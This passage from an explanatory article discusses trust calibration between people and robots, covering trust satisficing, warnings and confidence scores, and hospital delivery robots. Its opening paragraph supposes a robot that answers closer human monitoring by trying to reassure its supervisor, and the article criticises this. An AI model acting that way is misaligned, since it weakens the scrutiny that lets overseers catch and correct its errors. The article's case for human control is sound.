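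Some proposals for automatic trust repair could discourage these checks. Webb and Hunt list closer human monitoring as one sign of falling trust that could prompt a robot to start repairing it. If a supervisor is watching more closely because the robot has become less reliable, the robot should help her see what it is doing rather than try to reassure her.

### Correcting trust in both directions

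In 2020, de Visser and colleagues proposed longitudinal trust calibration, or adjusting trust throughout a long working relationship. This includes repairing trust that has fallen too low and "dampening" trust that has risen too high. Webb and Hunt cite de Visser and colleagues' suggestion that teammates could give timely warnings when a task may be too difficult for a robot. Naderi and colleagues mention confidence scores, which a robot can use to indicate its level of confidence in a result.

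For example, a delivery robot could warn its supervisor before entering a crowded lift, where it often makes mistakes. This could work better than a half-hourly reminder because it would direct her attention to a run that is more likely to go wrong. She would also have less reason to ignore it if most warnings were justified. But like the requests for help from Waymo's cars, the warnings wouldn't cover errors the robot failed to detect, and a supervisor who came to rely on them might stop looking at the other runs.

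Webb and Hunt argue for "trust satisficing", in which a team aims for sufficient trust rather than as much as possible. They have in mind work such as search and rescue, where the trust a task requires can change quickly. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need closer human control.

In one framework, the team agrees before a mission on when people should take more control. During the mission, the robots use behaviour such as delegation, interventions and movement to estimate how much their teammates trust them. If trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high for the robot's abilities, the team can lower it.

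Giving the person more control is the most useful of these options for a hospital. A supervisor could let the robot deliver linen on its own but approve each insulin delivery herself. The hospital would then not need to persuade her to trust the robot more than its record justifies.

The framework is still an outline. Webb and Hunt support one part of it with an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two rovers. Changes in trust were related to how closely people's movements matched those of the rover they used most. This suggests that a robot might be able to detect changes in trust without a questionnaire, but the experiment didn't test whether using that information would improve supervision.

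"Sufficient" trust is also an incomplete target, because it sets a minimum but no maximum. A supervisor may trust a robot enough to complete the day's deliveries and still trust it far more than she should. Webb and Hunt allow for dampening trust in such cases, but some of their proposed measures could miss the problem. They suggest that heavy reliance and few interventions may indicate robust trust, but, as with OPTIMo, these measures could count distraction as trust. Staging an occasional error, like the missed alarms in the spacecraft simulation, would help the hospital distinguish trust from distraction.
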